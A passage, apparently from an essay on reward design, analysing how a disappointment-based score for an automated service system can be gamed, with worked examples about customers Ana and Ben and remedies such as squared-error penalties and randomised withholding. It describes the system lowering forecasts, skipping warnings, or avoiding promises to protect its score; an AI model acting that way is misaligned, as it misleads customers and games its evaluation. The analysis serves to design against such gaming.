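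| The system's advertisement raised her expectation from 6 to 8, and she gets a 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Reviews led her to expect 8, and she gets an 8 | 8 | 8 |

The system can now raise its score only by improving the service or by not exaggerating. But in the second row, telling Ana the truth may spare her a real disappointment, and the system gets no credit for it. If the warning takes any effort, the system will not give it. Giving credit for lowering her expectation, but no further than the truth, would solve this, but it would also reward the system for correcting Ana while leaving Ben alone. It seems better to require honest forecasts for everyone and keep them out of the score.

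However, the charge penalizes honest forecasts of uncertain services. Suppose a service is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8, the system truthfully forecasts an average of 6, and Ana, who had no prior view, expects 6. Half the time she gets a 4 and her disappointment is 4, so the average charge is 2. A forecast of 4 would never incur a charge, so the system would soon be lowering people's expectations again.

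Penalising errors in both directions would help. If the penalty is the square of the error, an honest forecast of 6 has an average penalty of 4, while a lowered forecast of 4 has an average penalty of 8. The developer would still have to reward quality separately, because a system that always provided a 4 and always predicted a 4 would never be penalised.

Both the charge and the rule against credit also depend on knowing what Ana would have expected if the system had said nothing, which nobody can observe. A firm could estimate this for a group by withholding the system's messages from some customers at random, but the group's average may be far from Ana's own expectation. The estimate is also harder to make if customers who don't receive the messages hear about the service from those who do.

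Promises need different treatment, because a penalty for disappointment would miss some broken ones. If the firm promised Ben an 8 and he never believed it, he feels no disappointment at his 6, and the system receives no penalty. The developer should instead compare the service with the promise, which gives a shortfall of 2 for both Ana and Ben. But the system may respond by promising nothing, which would hurt customers who need a guarantee before they can plan. A firm that wants these customers to rely on it will have to choose the promises itself and hold the system to them.
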